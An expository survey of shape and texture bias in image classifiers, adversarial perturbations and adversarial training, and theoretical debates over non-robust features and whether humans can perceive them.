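# Shape, texture and non-robust features in image classifiers, and whether people can recognise what the classifiers use

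## What counts as a feature, a shape, a texture and an adversarial perturbation

An image classifier sorts pictures into fixed categories, such as cats, trucks and clocks. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from large collections of labelled pictures. Nobody tells the network which parts of a picture matter, so researchers have to work out afterwards what visual evidence it uses. They have mostly described that evidence in terms of shape and texture. Separate research found that a change too small for most people to notice can be computed to turn a classifier's correct answer into a wrong one. Researchers still dispute how this finding fits with the description in terms of shape and texture, and whether a person could recognise the evidence that such small changes exploit.

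### Classifiers and features

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. Each pixel contributes three, for red, green and blue, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. Much of the research uses two collections of pictures, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images in ten classes, such as airplane, frog and ship. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers. ImageNet holds more than a million photographs, and the version that most classifiers are trained on has 1,000 classes, some as specific as "tabby cat" and "Indian elephant". At the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels, an ImageNet photograph is about 150,000 numbers.

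The classifier is a function that takes this list, written $x$, and returns one score for each class. The class with the highest score is its answer. Millions of adjustable numbers, the parameters $\theta$, determine how it computes the scores. Training adjusts them to lower a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, which is large when the scores favour a class other than the true label $y$. The shape and texture debate is mainly about convolutional neural networks, or CNNs. A CNN slides small filters across the picture, and each filter produces a map of how strongly the picture matches it at every position. Later layers apply further filters to those maps.

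A feature is a function that takes an image and returns a number, which the classifier uses as evidence for a class. The number might measure how much orange the picture contains, or how strongly something like a pointed ear appears near the top, or it might be a weighted sum of pixels that has no name. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) defines a feature in nearly the same way, and requires a *useful* feature to correlate with its class. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of how networks store features, gives the broad definition and two narrower ones. One limits features to properties of the input that people can understand, and the other to properties to which any large enough network reliably devotes a neuron. The broad definition leaves open whether people can recognise everything a classifier uses, whereas requiring features to be understandable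 would make that true by definition.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) use "feature" only for what a network has learned, and call a property of the object itself, such as its colour, a "cue". Many later papers use "feature" for both.

### Where the shape and texture vocabulary comes from

In 1988 the psychologists Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones published an experiment on how young children learn the names of things. The researcher gave an unfamiliar wooden object a made-up name, "dax", and then, according to Scientific American, brought out seven other toys. Some had the same shape as the dax but were larger or smaller, some were the same size but made of cloth or sponge, and some matched it in size and texture but not in shape. The researcher picked up each one and asked, "is this a dax?" By about the age of two,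 children systematically gave the name to the objects of the same shape. Psychologists call this tendency the shape bias.

Kucker, Samuelson and colleagues review thirty years of follow-up work in *Reproducibility and a Unifying Explanation* and find that the shape bias is robust. When experimenters taught young children the bias early, the children's noun vocabulary grew faster outside the laboratory. The bias does not apply in every case, however. English-speaking children who hear "some dax" applied to a non-solid substance extend the name by material rather than shape. By the age of three, they extend the name of an object with eyes or feet only to things that resemble it in several ways, including texture. Around their first birthday, children recognise objects largely by distinctive parts, such as a duck's bill or a cat's whiskers, and only later by overall form.

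Machine-learning researchers then took up the idea. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) compared networks with human word learners and noted that adults show the shape bias more strongly than children do. According to Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, the developmental findings also inspired the best-known test of shape against texture in networks, though its procedure differs in several ways from the one psychologists use with children. Geirhos and colleagues cite the 1988 experiment for the claim that shape is the single most important cue in human object recognition, but a study about naming new toys is limited support for such a broad claim. They also observe that people easily recognise line drawings and cave paintings, which is evident without an experiment.

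The term "texture" came to this field from vision science and computer graphics. Portilla and Simoncelli (2000), in *A Parametric Texture Model Based on Joint Statistics of Complex Wavelet Coefficients*, loosely describe texture images as homogeneous and made of repeated elements that vary somewhat at random in position, size, colour or orientation. They build on Béla Julesz's 1962 conjecture that there is a set of statistics such that any two textures that match on all of them look the same to a person at a glance. Julesz and colleagues later proposed that statistics on pairs of pixels would be enough, then disproved this by constructing textures that matched on those statistics but looked plainly different. The general idea survived, and Portilla and Simoncelli tested their own list of statistics by synthesis. They measured the statistics of a sample texture, adjusted random noise until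 its statistics matched, and compared the two pictures by eye, since a visible difference would mean the list was incomplete.

Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, kept this method but took their statistics from a CNN that had learned to recognise objects. Write $F_{ik}$ for the response of filter $i$ at position $k$ in one layer of the network. Their texture description for that layer is the table of sums

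$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik} F_{jk}.$$

Each entry in the table measures how much two filters respond in the same places. Because each entry is a sum over all positions, the table doesn't show where those places were. When Gatys and colleagues ran the procedure on an ordinary photograph instead of a texture, the result preserved small neighbourhoods but lost the overall arrangement. This made the contrast with shape precise by defining texture as what remains when position is discarded. The procedure also led to style transfer, which applies the texture of one picture to the layout of another. Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer to make cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin.

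### Shape, texture and colour, and a cat that has all three

The current definitions broadly agree. Geirhos and colleagues define a texture as an image region whose statistics are stationary, meaning about the same throughout the region. They distinguish an object's silhouette, its outer contour, from its shape, which includes all the contours that describe its three-dimensional form. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) divides shape into global shape, the outline of the object, and local shape, the form of its parts. It adds colour as a third kind of evidence, independent of layout and texture. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) emphasises repetition. A texture repeats within patches of various sizes, as honeycomb does, while a shape is a structure that does not repeat. An iPod and a comic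 book have almost the same global shape, a rectangle, but different local shapes.

Shape and texture, and sometimes colour, are *canonical* features, meaning that researchers define them in human terms, without reference to any trained model. In the study of network internals, the word means nearly the opposite. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) uses "canonical units" to mean a unique and complete list of the elementary features inside a model, which researchers would have to discover.

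Shape and texture are easy to tell apart in extreme cases but harder to separate in between. Cutting a photograph of a tabby cat into small squares and shuffling them destroys the cat's outline but hardly affects the fur, since nearly any square from the cat's flank shows the same striped coat. The outline is therefore global shape, and the fur is texture. The contour of an ear is harder to classify. It does not repeat across a surface, so Kim and colleagues would count it as local shape, but it survives the shuffling, as the fur does, if the squares are large enough to hold an ear. The fur is also hard to classify up close, where every hair is a thin curved contour and part of the ear's edge may be only a line where the hairs change direction.

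The neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte said in Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*, "You can think of texture as shape at a fine scale." Geirhos and colleagues similarly note that one bottle is an object while many bottles side by side are a texture. So whether an ear counts as shape or texture depends partly on the size of the squares, which the experimenter chooses. Two studies that agree on what a classifier does can therefore still disagree about its use of "texture".

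Spatial frequency measures how finely a pattern varies across an image, regardless of which objects or parts the image shows. From across a room, you can see a newspaper page's columns, headlines and photographs, but not its individual letters. The letters are high-frequency detail and the layout is low-frequency. Blurring a picture removes high frequencies in much the same way. Burgert and colleagues include high-frequency variation in their definition of texture. This fits fine textures, but a zebra's broad stripes are a texture with a fairly low frequency, and the crisp edge of a silhouette needs high frequencies even though it is part of a shape.

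### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make a classifier give a wrong answer. The definition has barely moved in a decade. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) it consists of two conditions on a change $\delta$ to an image $x$ with true label $y$:

$$f(x+\delta) \neq y, \qquad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon,$$

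where $f$ is the classifier's answer. A targeted attack asks for more, namely that the answer be one particular wrong class. The number $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, and the subscript $p$ fixes how one measures the size of the change.

The size of a perturbation is usually limited in one of two ways. The per-pixel budget, written $\ell_\infty$, caps the change to each colour value separately. The whole-image budget, $\ell_2$, caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a large change in one place leaves less for the rest of the image. If colour values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image allows changing a single value by half its range, or all 3,072 values by about 2.3 of the original 255 levels each.

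The first argument for a per-pixel budget came from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), who pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that ordinary digital images discard any difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a sensible classifier should not change its answer over a difference that small. Budgets soon became too large for this argument to justify. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, allowed changes of up to 8 levels out of 255 on CIFAR-10. They justified the choice of allowed changes by perceptual similarity, meaning that the perturbed image should still look like the original.

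A budget of this kind is a crude measure of what people see. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, treats it as a model of the attacker and warns against taking it for a complete theory of perceptual similarity. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (Borji, 2022) gives the example of a slight rotation, which counts as a large change by these measures but is hard for people to notice. Erasing a few important edges counts as a small change but can alter what a person sees. Papers often add that adversarial perturbations are mostly imperceptible and carry no meaning, as *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) does. These are claims about people and need evidence about people, because the definition covers only the size of the change and the wrong answer.

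Random noise within the budget is a poor attack, because its effects on the scores tend to cancel. An attacker who has the network can do better by computing the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, written $\nabla_x L$. For each colour value, the gradient shows whether raising that value slightly would raise or lower the loss. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues moves every value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

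$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)).$$

They explain why this single step is so effective with a simple classifier that multiplies each of $n$ pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average magnitude $m$, the step shifts the total by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$.

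In a deep network the gradient changes as the image changes, so one large step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues made the standard attack, takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any value outside the budget back to the nearest allowed one. For training on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2 levels each, with a budget of 8, from a random starting point inside the budget. A colour value of 120 in the original picture could end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and a step that took it to 129 would be cut back to 128. The method needs the network's parameters, but an attacker without them can compute a perturbation on a separately trained model and try it on the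 target. If it works there too, the perturbation *transfers*.

Adversarial training turns the attack into part of the lesson. At each step of training, the procedure runs PGD against the network as it currently stands, replaces the training images with the perturbed versions, keeps the correct labels, and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on those. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as a minimum over a maximum:

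$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right],$$

where $S$ is the set of changes within the budget and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over labelled images. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier used a milder version, which gave equal weight to the loss on original and on perturbed images. With seven attack steps for every update, the full procedure takes roughly eight times the computation of ordinary training. Its product is a *robust model*, and a classifier that has learned from ordinary images alone is a *standard model*. "Robust" always refers to a particular budget: a network that has practised against changes of 8 levels carries no promise about changes of 16.

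### Robust, shape-like, recognisable

Whether a feature is robust, whether it is shape or texture, and whether a person can recognise it are separate questions, but writers often treat an answer to one as an answer to another. A non-robust feature is, roughly, one that helps classify ordinary images but that a perturbation within the budget can make count as evidence against the correct class. Borji lists shape, edges and corners among the robust features and gives texture as the example of a non-robust one. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, call non-robust features "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans". *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* makes the more cautious claim that being unrecognisable is a general side effect of being brittle.

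These links may hold for the features that classifiers learn, but the definitions don't guarantee them. A leopard's spots are texture, and their contrast is far too strong for a change of 8 levels to erase. Suppose instead that every photograph labelled "boat" contained a faint outline of a boat, two levels darker than the sky. That outline would be a shape, and anyone could recognise it once software had raised the contrast. Yet a perturbation well within the usual size limit could erase it or replace it with the outline of a truck.

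A person can have access to a pattern at three levels. A pattern is *detectable* if the person can see that it is there, for instance by picking out the altered picture from a pair. It is *influential* if it shifts the person's choices, which an experimenter can measure by asking for quick decisions between two classes and counting how often the pattern changes them. It is *recognisable* if the person can say what it shows. Kim and colleagues tested recognisability by asking 88 participants to name the class in a series of shape and texture images. A pattern can be influential without being detectable, because people's guesses can lean towards a class even when they have noticed nothing unusual.

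People can see a pattern without recognising what it represents. Goodfellow and colleagues printed the most damaging perturbation for a simple classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. At a quarter of the full brightness range, the perturbation is plainly visible and people can still read the digits underneath. But Goodfellow and colleagues judged that the pattern is not readily recognisable as related to the difference between a 3 and a 7. They based this on looking at the picture themselves and did not test other observers.

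## Theory: what makes a feature non-robust, and whether that makes it incomprehensible

Ilyas and colleagues called non-robust features incomprehensible to humans and defined them formally by comparing how well a feature predicts the label on ordinary images and under attack. Simple mathematical models show how a feature can predict very well on ordinary images and very badly under attack. The definition does not measure what people see, so whether a person could recognise such a feature needs a separate argument.

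### Usefulness with and without an attacker

The definitions assume two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Labelled images $(x, y)$ come from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Ilyas and colleagues shift and rescale every feature $f$ to have mean 0 and variance 1 over $\mathcal{D}$, so that larger values alone don't make a feature seem more useful.

A feature is *$\rho$-useful*, for some $\rho > 0$, if

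$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho.$$

The product $y f(x)$ is positive when the feature's sign matches the label and negative when it doesn't. Its average over $\mathcal{D}$ is the feature's correlation with the label. Flipping the sign of a negatively correlated feature makes it useful too.

A feature is *$\gamma$-robustly useful*, for some $\gamma > 0$, if it stays correlated with the label under attack:

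$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma.$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of changes that the budget allows for image $x$, and $\inf$ is the lowest value that any of them can produce. The attacker picks the worst change for each image separately before the average is taken. A *useful, non-robust feature* has a $\rho$ clearly above zero but does not satisfy the second condition for any $\gamma \ge 0$. Its average under attack is below zero, so it counts against the correct label.

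Suppose a feature equals 1 for every cat and $-1$ for every dog. If the attacker can move its value by at most 0.1, the correlation drops from 1 to 0.9 and the feature is robust. If the attacker can move it by 1.5, the correlation becomes $-0.5$ and the same feature is non-robust. Whether a feature is robust therefore depends on both the feature and how large a change the attacker is allowed to make.

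In this framework a classifier multiplies each of its features by a weight $w_f$, adds a constant $b$, and answers with the sign of the total:

$$C(x) = \mathrm{sgn}\Big(b + \sum_{f} w_f \cdot f(x)\Big).$$

Ordinary training uses whatever correlates with the label, whether or not an attacker could reverse it, while adversarial training discourages reliance on reversible features.

### Ten thousand weak inputs

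Before these definitions appeared, *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) described a small artificial problem in which a highly predictive feature is also fragile. Each example has one strong input and many weak ones. The strong input equals the label $y$ with probability $p$, say 95%, and its opposite otherwise. Each weak input is drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small.

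Suppose there are 10,000 weak inputs with $\eta = 0.03$. The sign of each one matches the label only about 51% of the time. Averaging them all keeps the mean at $0.03y$ but shrinks the standard deviation from 1 to $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$. The mean is then three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, so the sign of the average matches the label 99.87% of the time.

An attacker who can change each input by up to 0.06 can shift every weak input by that amount against the label. The shift is small compared with each input's random variation, but averaging doesn't cancel it because every weak input shifts in the same direction. The mean moves from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, and the sign of the average matches the label only 0.13% of the time.

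The definitions of Ilyas and colleagues put numbers on the contrast, once each feature has variance 1:

| Feature | Correlation with the label | Correlation under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One weak input | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Average of the weak inputs | 0.95 | −0.95 |
| Strong input | 0.90 | 0.84 |

On ordinary data the average is the better feature, and a classifier trained for accuracy alone will lean on it. Tsipras and colleagues prove that no cleverer classifier escapes the problem. If a classifier errs on a fraction $e$ of ordinary examples, its accuracy against a budget of at least $2\eta$ is at most

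$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,e.$$

With $p = 0.95$ this is $19e$. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy gets at most 19% right under attack, and one with 96% gets at most 76%.

This happens because attacked examples of one class look like ordinary examples of the other. Suppose the strong input agrees with the label and the attacker has shifted the weak inputs to match the opposite class. The classifier then receives the same combination that the opposite class produces in the 5% of cases where its strong input is wrong. To get those cases right, a very accurate classifier has to follow the weak inputs over the strong one, which gives the wrong answer under attack. More training data can't help, because the conflict is in the distribution. A classifier that uses only the strong input is 95% accurate with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues show that adversarial training of a standard kind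 of linear classifier leads to this solution, provided the weak inputs are slightly stronger than in the example ($\eta$ of at least 0.04).

They also looked for the same pattern in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. An ordinary linear classifier gave weight even to inputs weakly correlated with the label, while the robust one ignored inputs whose correlation was below a threshold. An ordinary classifier trained on only the better-correlated inputs was robust without adversarial training. Adding more inputs raised its accuracy but lowered its robustness.

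It is less clear that classifying photographs forces the same choice between accuracy and robustness. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) proves, for a class of simple models, that the trade-off comes entirely from features that are both useful and non-robust. This doesn't show that the trade-off exists for photographs. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) concludes that it is not intrinsic to image classification. The paper proves that if images of different classes are far enough apart, no allowed change can turn one into the other, and some classifier can be both accurate and robust. Its measurements support this separation in standard image collections but can't guarantee it for every possible photograph. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such cases exist, and describe one where a perfectly accurate and robust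 classifier is possible but ordinary training produces an accurate, fragile one. So a classifier may use non-robust features even when it doesn't need them.

### Directions in which the data hardly vary

The weak inputs are fragile because the attacker's small step is large compared with the spread of their average. Ilyas and colleagues generalise this with two classes that each form a bell-shaped cloud of points, one centred on $\mu_*$ and the other on $-\mu_*$. Both clouds have the same covariance $\Sigma_*$, a table that records how far the points spread in each direction. The best classifier for this problem is

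$$\mathrm{sign}\left(x^\top \Sigma_*^{-1}\mu_*\right),$$

which, when the directions vary independently, weights each one by its mean divided by its variance.

Suppose there are just two directions, one wide and one narrow. In the wide direction the class means are $\pm 2$ and the standard deviation is 1. In the narrow direction the means are $\pm 0.02$ and the standard deviation is 0.01. The two directions are equally informative because both separate the classes by the same number of standard deviations. The classifier gives the wide direction a weight of 2 and the narrow one a weight of $0.02/0.0001 = 200$. A point at the centre of the positive class scores $4 + 4 = 8$. Moving it 0.05 towards the negative class in the wide direction lowers its score by 0.1. Moving it the same distance in the narrow direction lowers its score by 10, to $-2$, which changes the predicted class.

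The classifier in effect measures distance in units of the data's own spread, and an attacker with a whole-image ($\ell_2$) budget measures it equally in all directions. Ilyas and colleagues trace vulnerability to this mismatch. Their first theorem replaces the fixed budget with a price $C$ on the size of the perturbation. The attack then raises the average loss by

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(1+\frac{1}{C\sigma_i-1}\right)^2 - d,$$

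where $d$ is the number of directions and $\sigma_i$ is the variance in direction $i$. A direction with $C\sigma_i = 10$ adds about 1.2 to the sum, and one with $C\sigma_i = 1.1$ adds 121. For a fixed total variance, the damage is smallest when all the variances are equal and the clouds are round.

The loss in this theorem measures how badly a perturbed point fits the distribution of its own class, and it does not depend on the class means. Perturbing a point along a narrow direction therefore raises the loss even if both classes have the same mean there and the direction carries no information about the label. A useful non-robust feature must be a narrow direction that also separates the classes, as in the two-direction example.

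Their second theorem describes what adversarial training learns in this setting. For small enough budgets it finds the true means but replaces the covariance with

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma_* + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma_* + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma_*^2},$$

where $I$ is the covariance of a round cloud and $1/\lambda$ grows with the budget. With $1/\lambda = 0.0001$, the wide direction hardly changes. The estimated variance of the narrow one rises from 0.0001 to about 0.00026, and its weight falls from 200 to about 76. The step of 0.05 that changed the answer before now leaves the central point on the correct side. The robust classifier has learned to treat the narrow direction as noisier than it is, and gives up some accuracy on ordinary data in return.

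Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, found a more drastic version of this in a small network. The work starts from the rival explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), which attributes adversarial vulnerability at least partly to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so that they overlap and interfere. Elimadi's network had to store 100 features in 20 dimensions. Elimadi multiplied 30 of the features by 6 and called them robust, and multiplied the other 70 by 0.2 and called them non-robust. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 non-robust features in all four settings tested, while ordinary training dropped none in two of them.

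If this carries over to real classifiers, the two explanations are compatible, because losing the fragile features would leave less to pack together. But Elimadi decided in advance that "non-robust" meant faint, and the attack was several times larger than the highest value a faint feature could take. The network's task was also to reproduce its input, with no class labels, so the experiment can't show whether the features a photograph classifier drops are useful for telling classes apart.

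### Correlation minus non-robustness

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, asked what such features might look like and began with features that are weighted sums of pixels. Let $a$ be the list of weights, and let the images have mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$. The feature is

$$f(x) = \frac{a^\top x}{\|a\|_\Sigma}, \qquad \|a\|_\Sigma = \sqrt{a^\top \Sigma a},$$

where the denominator is the standard deviation of $a^\top x$ and gives the feature a variance of 1. Because $f$ is linear, the feature of a perturbed image is the feature of the image plus the feature of the perturbation. The attacked correlation therefore splits:

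$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} y f(x+\delta)\right] = \mathbb{E}[y f(x)] + \mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \frac{y\,a^\top\delta}{\|a\|_\Sigma}\right].$$

The label $y$ makes no difference in the last term, since the attacker can use $-\delta$ wherever $\delta$ is allowed. The lowest value of $a^\top\delta$ within the budget is $-\epsilon\|a\|_*$, where $\|a\|_*$ is the *dual norm*. For a per-pixel budget the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, and for a whole-image budget it is the ordinary length of $a$. The result is

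$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]}_{\text{correlation}} \;-\; \underbrace{\epsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}}_{\text{non-robustness}}.$$

The weights in the average of the 10,000 weak inputs sum to 1, and the average's standard deviation across both classes is about 0.0316, so a budget of 0.06 gives a non-robustness of 1.90. Subtracting this from the correlation of 0.95 gives $-0.95$, which matches the table.

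The second term doesn't depend on the labels. A pixel pattern is non-robust if real images vary little along it, however well it predicts the class. Goh used this to plot usefulness against robustness for telling trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10. The features were the patterns along which the images vary most, then next most, and so on. Patterns of high spatial frequency were less robust and less useful. No single pattern was clearly both useful and non-robust, so Goh combined patterns to build features that were.

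One way to construct a non-robust feature is to combine many fragile patterns that are almost useless individually. Goh gave each pattern a plus or minus sign, depending on whether it was slightly more indicative of trucks or of frogs, and added them up. This applies Tsipras and colleagues' averaging trick to real images, and Goh considers it the closest construction to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind.

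The other construction mixes a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. Suppose the robust feature has a correlation of 0.8, which falls by 0.1 under attack, and the useless one has a correlation of 0, which falls by 5. Suppose also that the two features are uncorrelated, their weight lists are at right angles, and the attack budget covers the whole image. Adding one fifth of the useless feature to the robust one and rescaling gives a feature with a correlation of 0.78, which falls by 0.99 under attack to about $-0.2$. The mixture is therefore a useful, non-robust feature by the formal definition.

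This exposes a flaw in the definition. The mixture gets all its information about the class from its robust part, and its fragility from a part unrelated to the class. In an image classifier, the robust part could be the outline of a truck, and the other part a faint pattern that also affects the feature's value. An attacker could then change that value by altering the faint pattern, which carries no information about trucks. So we can't infer from a feature meeting the definition that the pattern an attacker alters is itself evidence for a class.

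Ilyas and colleagues accept the point about the definition but argue that their experiments rule out this kind of mixture as the explanation. They trained new classifiers on perturbed, relabelled images, and these classifiers could classify ordinary photographs, which shouldn't work if the perturbations had changed only useless parts. Goh agrees that the experiments distinguish the two constructions and finds this surprising, because no concise definition distinguishes them.

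### Whether every dataset has non-robust features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, went further and called the definition of non-robust features vacuous. The definition allows a feature to be any function, including one that behaves strangely on images that never occur. As a result, every distribution has non-robust features, and every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all the data.

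A useful non-robust feature need not reveal a hidden pattern in photographs. Digital photographs store colour values as whole numbers. Given any robust feature $f$, we can define $f'$ to equal $f$ when every colour value is a whole number and $-f$ otherwise. The two features agree on every photograph, so $f'$ is as useful as $f$. But adding 0.5 to a single colour value flips the sign of $f'$, so $f'$ is non-robust.

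An obvious fix is to count only functions that a classifier computes. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) defines features as the units in a network's last layer before the final decision. *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) derives them from a mathematical approximation of neural networks and measures usefulness by accuracy instead of correlation. Both definitions exclude $f'$ unless some network learns it. The drawback is that a non-robust feature then belongs to a particular classifier or family of classifiers, and it takes further evidence to show that it belongs to the images.

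Correlation with the label can miss useful features. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022) compares a definition based on each class's average with one based on the full distribution of values, and finds cases where they disagree. If a feature is always 0 for one class and is $+10$ or $-10$ equally often for the other, the averages are equal and the correlation is zero. But the feature still separates the classes perfectly, and a small perturbation can't make the two classes' values match.

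Nakkiran also gave an example of vulnerability with no fragile pattern in the data. The images are the size of CIFAR-10 images and are either all black ($-1$) or all white ($+1$). Each pixel has random noise of up to 0.1, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple brightness rule tells black from white even when an attacker can move every pixel by 0.9. Nakkiran trained a standard network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel, half a percent of the distance from black to white, then flipped its prediction on almost all new images.

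To fit a wrongly labelled white square, the network has to separate it from correctly labelled white squares that differ from it only in pixel noise. Its output then changes sharply with tiny changes to the image. The network was robust when Nakkiran stopped training after one pass through the data, before it had fitted the wrong labels.

In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied that they had never claimed all adversarial perturbations exploit useful features. Some may exploit "bugs", such as quirks that a network picks up from having too few examples. They claimed that useful non-robust features exist and cause part of the vulnerability, so fixing every bug would not remove it. They noted that networks trained on the squares become vulnerable only with label noise or overfitting, and saw this as further evidence that the data matter. Nakkiran had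 also constructed perturbations of real images that don't transfer to other networks, and they accepted these as examples of bugs.

This answers the objection based on the squares but not the charge of vacuity. Engstrom and colleagues did not address that charge directly, though in their reply to Goh they called a more precise framework an important direction for future research. The squares are also relevant to whether people can recognise what a classifier uses. If an attack exploits a quirk of one network's training, there may be no pattern associated with the class to recognise.

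### From "brittle" to "incomprehensible"

Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust features brittle and "(thus)" incomprehensible, so they treat incomprehensibility as a consequence of brittleness. Their formulas include no human observer. Human perception matters only in the choice of $\Delta$, the set of allowed changes, which researchers try to limit to changes that people would ignore. Ilyas and colleagues stress this themselves when they call adversarial vulnerability a human phenomenon.

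That choice suggests an argument for the "thus". If people give the same answer before and after a perturbation, they can't be relying on whatever the perturbation reversed. This is sound, but it shows only that people don't use the feature for that judgement. They may still be able to notice and describe it, just as someone who reads a printed letter correctly may also notice the watermark in the paper.

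Similarly, the formal definition of a robust feature in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* requires only that the feature stay correlated with its class after an attack, but the paper's informal explanation adds that the feature remains "readily recognizable".

A counterexample shows that the inference fails. Suppose every image is 32 by 32 pixels of mid-grey (value 128) with faint stripes that run vertically in one class and horizontally in the other. The stripes alternate between values of 132 and 124 every two pixels, so each is 4 levels out of 255 away from the grey. A feature that measures how much more vertical than horizontal the stripes are predicts the label perfectly, with a correlation of 1.

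To turn vertical stripes into horizontal ones, an attacker subtracts one pattern and adds the other. At each pixel, the two patterns either agree or differ by 8 levels, so a budget of 8/255, which Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, is just enough to swap the classes. The correlation goes from 1 to $-1$, which makes the feature as non-robust as a perfectly accurate feature can be.

Whether a person can see the stripes depends partly on their contrast, which vision scientists define as the difference between the lightest and darkest luminance, divided by twice the average. Using pixel values in place of luminance gives $8/256$, or about 3%. On an ordinary screen the light output rises faster than the pixel value, so the real contrast would be nearer 7%, but 3% is the stricter test of whether the stripes are visible.

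In *Application of Fourier Analysis to the Visibility of Gratings*, Campbell and Robson (1968) measured contrast thresholds by adjusting the contrast of stripes on a screen until they could barely detect them. In a field two degrees wide, about 2 cm seen from 57 cm away, the threshold was lowest at 4 light-dark cycles per degree. The example has exactly 4 cycles per degree when shown at that size. At 8 cycles per degree, telling smooth stripes from sharp-edged ones took about 40 times the threshold contrast. Since contrast can't exceed 100%, the threshold there must have been below 2.5%, and it was lower still at 4 cycles. Sharp-edged stripes like those in the example were about 1.27 times easier to detect than smooth ones. Campbell and Robson were the only two observers, but eye clinics get similar results with a different test.

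The Pelli-Robson chart shows letters of one size that become steadily fainter. Its contrast runs from 100% down to 0.56%, according to *Measuring the Contrast Sensitivity Function in Non-Neovascular and Neovascular Age-Related Macular Degeneration*. *Assessing the impact of glazing and window shade systems on view clarity* gives 2.0 as the normal score, which means reading letters at 1% contrast. A score of 1.5 or less, which means needing about 3% contrast, counts as visual impairment. Readers have to name the letters, so the chart tests recognition as well as detection.

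Vision researchers also test whether people can make the distinction in the example. In *Binocular Summation Is Intact in Intermittent Exotropia After Surgery*, participants saw faint stripes for a sixth of a second and pressed a key to report whether the stripes were vertical or horizontal. People with normal sight should be able to do this at 3% contrast and a suitable viewing distance. The feature is recognisable because they could describe it as "vertical stripes", even though an attacker can reverse it.

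A person would see the stripes change direction in this example, although adversarial perturbations are supposed to be imperceptible. But the theorems and experiments limit perturbations with numerical budgets, which don't guarantee invisibility. The same 8 levels that are conspicuous on plain grey may be invisible on gravel or fur. If $\Delta$ contained only changes that people can't see, the inference would be stronger, because nobody could tell an image from its altered version, and so nobody could see which class the reversed feature now favoured.

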